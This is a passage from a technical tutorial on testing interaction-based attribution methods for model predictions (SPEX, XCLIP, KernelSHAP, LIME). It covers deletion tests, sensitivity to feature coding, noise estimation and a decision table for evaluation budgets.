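Deletion and insertion tests remove or add players in order of importance, but pair scores do not provide a single order. In the three-word example, the best single word to keep is "impress", with a value of 2, but the best pair is "never fails", with a value of 1, which does not include "impress". Ranking by Shapley values would keep the pair "never impress", which scores −2.

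Baniecki and colleagues search separately at each size for the set with the highest predicted value and the set with the lowest. They run the model on both and add up the differences in output over all sizes. For 58 players, this takes at most 116 evaluations. A random explanation gets a total of about zero. The test depends only on how the explanation ranks the sets, so doubling every score would not change the result.

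One method Baniecki and colleagues tested, XCLIP, scores only pairs of one word piece and one image patch. It failed to rank the sets correctly. They attribute this to XCLIP leaving out the effects of individual word pieces and patches, as well as pairs within the text and within the image.

But XCLIP did best in another of their tests. They combined four pictures into one image, named the objects in the caption, and measured what share of the interaction strength had the right sign. With four objects, XCLIP scored 0.92 and their own method between 0.81 and 0.86. Grad-ECLIP, which produces heat maps, scored 0.28, barely above the 0.25 expected by chance. Part of that failure is due to the test's design, since a heat map can't show which patch belongs to which word. XCLIP's mixed results show that an explanation can link the right words and patches and still predict the output poorly.

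SPEX performed poorly on a removal test when it had too few masks. Butler and colleagues gave each method 8·n·log₂ n masks, then removed the players that the method predicted would change the output most. SPEX outperformed the lasso on only one of four datasets, the film reviews.

### Splitting groups and moving their boundaries

One can apply the earlier check for interactions hidden inside a group by cutting each sentence into two halves of ten words. This takes one evaluation of the intact text, 20 with one sentence removed and 40 with one half removed. If the score drops from removing the two halves separately do not add up to the drop from removing the whole sentence, one can re-score the text with the halves as players. The sentence's old coefficient should then equal the sum of the halves' coefficients plus their interaction. If the coefficients come from a fit, a large gap between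 the old coefficient and this sum suggests noise or interactions above the chosen order.

For the fifth check, one can remove 20-word windows that start mid-sentence, of which there are 19. Removing such a window can reveal, for example, a fact that appears on both sides of a sentence boundary.

In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) ran related experiments on tables, changing how a column was coded. They explained one person's income prediction twice with the same model, first using exact age and then using age sorted into 12 ranges. Age fell from first to fifth place in the SHAP ranking. In other experiments, putting White respondents in one category with either Asian or Black respondents reduced the importance of race to nearly zero. The researchers warn that a company could use such choices to hide discrimination.

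In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) repeated the age experiment with a random forest and 120 people and found much more stable rankings. The three most important columns usually stayed the same, although the size of age's score changed. The two studies used different datasets and models, and Hwang and colleagues focused on the rank of age itself, which can fall several places while the rest of the ranking hardly changes.

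Patel also found that goodness of fit did not reveal the change in age's score. LIME's median R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 under every coding of age, even with three wide ranges, where the score clearly changed.

These results do not apply directly to groups of words. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, recoding age is equivalent to explaining the same model for a different input and different background data. Recoding therefore changes the value function, whereas moving a group boundary only changes which of the function's values the explanation uses.

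### Repeating with new samples

A change in the scores means little unless it is larger than the change between two runs on the same input. Patel measured both and found that KernelSHAP's score for age changed 2.4 to 59 times as much under recoding as between repeated runs. LIME's score changed more under recoding than between runs in only two of the six codings, so for the other four, a user comparing two single runs could not have told whether recoding or chance caused the difference.

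Patel used the same random draws before and after recoding but new draws for the repeated runs. This is sensible because shared draws make small changes easier to detect. A change smaller than the variation between repeated runs may therefore still be real.

In the 400-word case, one can estimate the noise without new evaluations by randomly splitting the 2,000 sentence masks in half and fitting each half separately. The difference between the two fits has about twice the standard error of the full fit, or slightly more. If the strongest pair in one half does not stand out in the other, it is too early to split those two sentences into smaller features.

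### Testing one pair directly

The strongest of 1,653 fitted pairs is likely to have an exaggerated score, because picking the maximum favors pairs whose errors happen to be large. A direct test avoids this by using four fresh evaluations in each context: with both players, with each one alone and with neither. The result depends on the context and can differ from a correct fitted score. For "never" and "fails", the earlier values were 10 and 4, while the correct fitted score was 7. The test should therefore start with the intact text and then use several random contexts. The remaining 104 evaluations cover 26 contexts, which could all go to one pair or be divided among a few.

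Kang and colleagues tested a SPEX result directly by removing a whole sentence rather than single words. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the altered trolley question correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX assigned a negative effect on the correct answer to many words in the last sentence, which says that pulling the lever may cause physical strain. This seemed odd, because the sentence is a reason not to pull the lever and should make the correct answer more likely. But when they removed it, accuracy rose to 20.8%. The test supports SPEX's overall finding about the sentence, but not its scores for particular word combinations.

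### Decision table

The budgets below cover fitting one input and do not include the checks. With 5,000 evaluations, the 2·n·log₂ n rule limits n to about 300 players.

| Players before grouping | Budget | Question | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 | 5,000, or at least 2^n | Any | None: evaluate every coalition |
| 13 to 30 | 5,000, or about 10 per coefficient | Which pairs act together? | Fit all singles and pairs |
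| 30 to 300 | 5,000, or at least 2·n·log₂ n | Which interactions of any order are strongest? | Tree-based search without residual correction |
| More than 300 | 5,000 | Which parts act together, and which words in them? | Fit pairs of sentences, then open the strongest pair |
| Hundreds | Over 30,000 | Which sets of up to five act together, even if their subsets have no effect? | SPEX |
| Any number | 2^g for g groups | Which passage matters? | Form at most 12 groups and evaluate every coalition |
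| Any number | About 10 per player | How much does each word matter on average? | Fit single scores only |
| Any number, in 20-word sentences | About 10.5 per word | Which words in the same sentence interact in the intact text? | Remove single words and within-sentence pairs |
| Any number | 4 per context | Do these two words interact? | None: test the pair directly |
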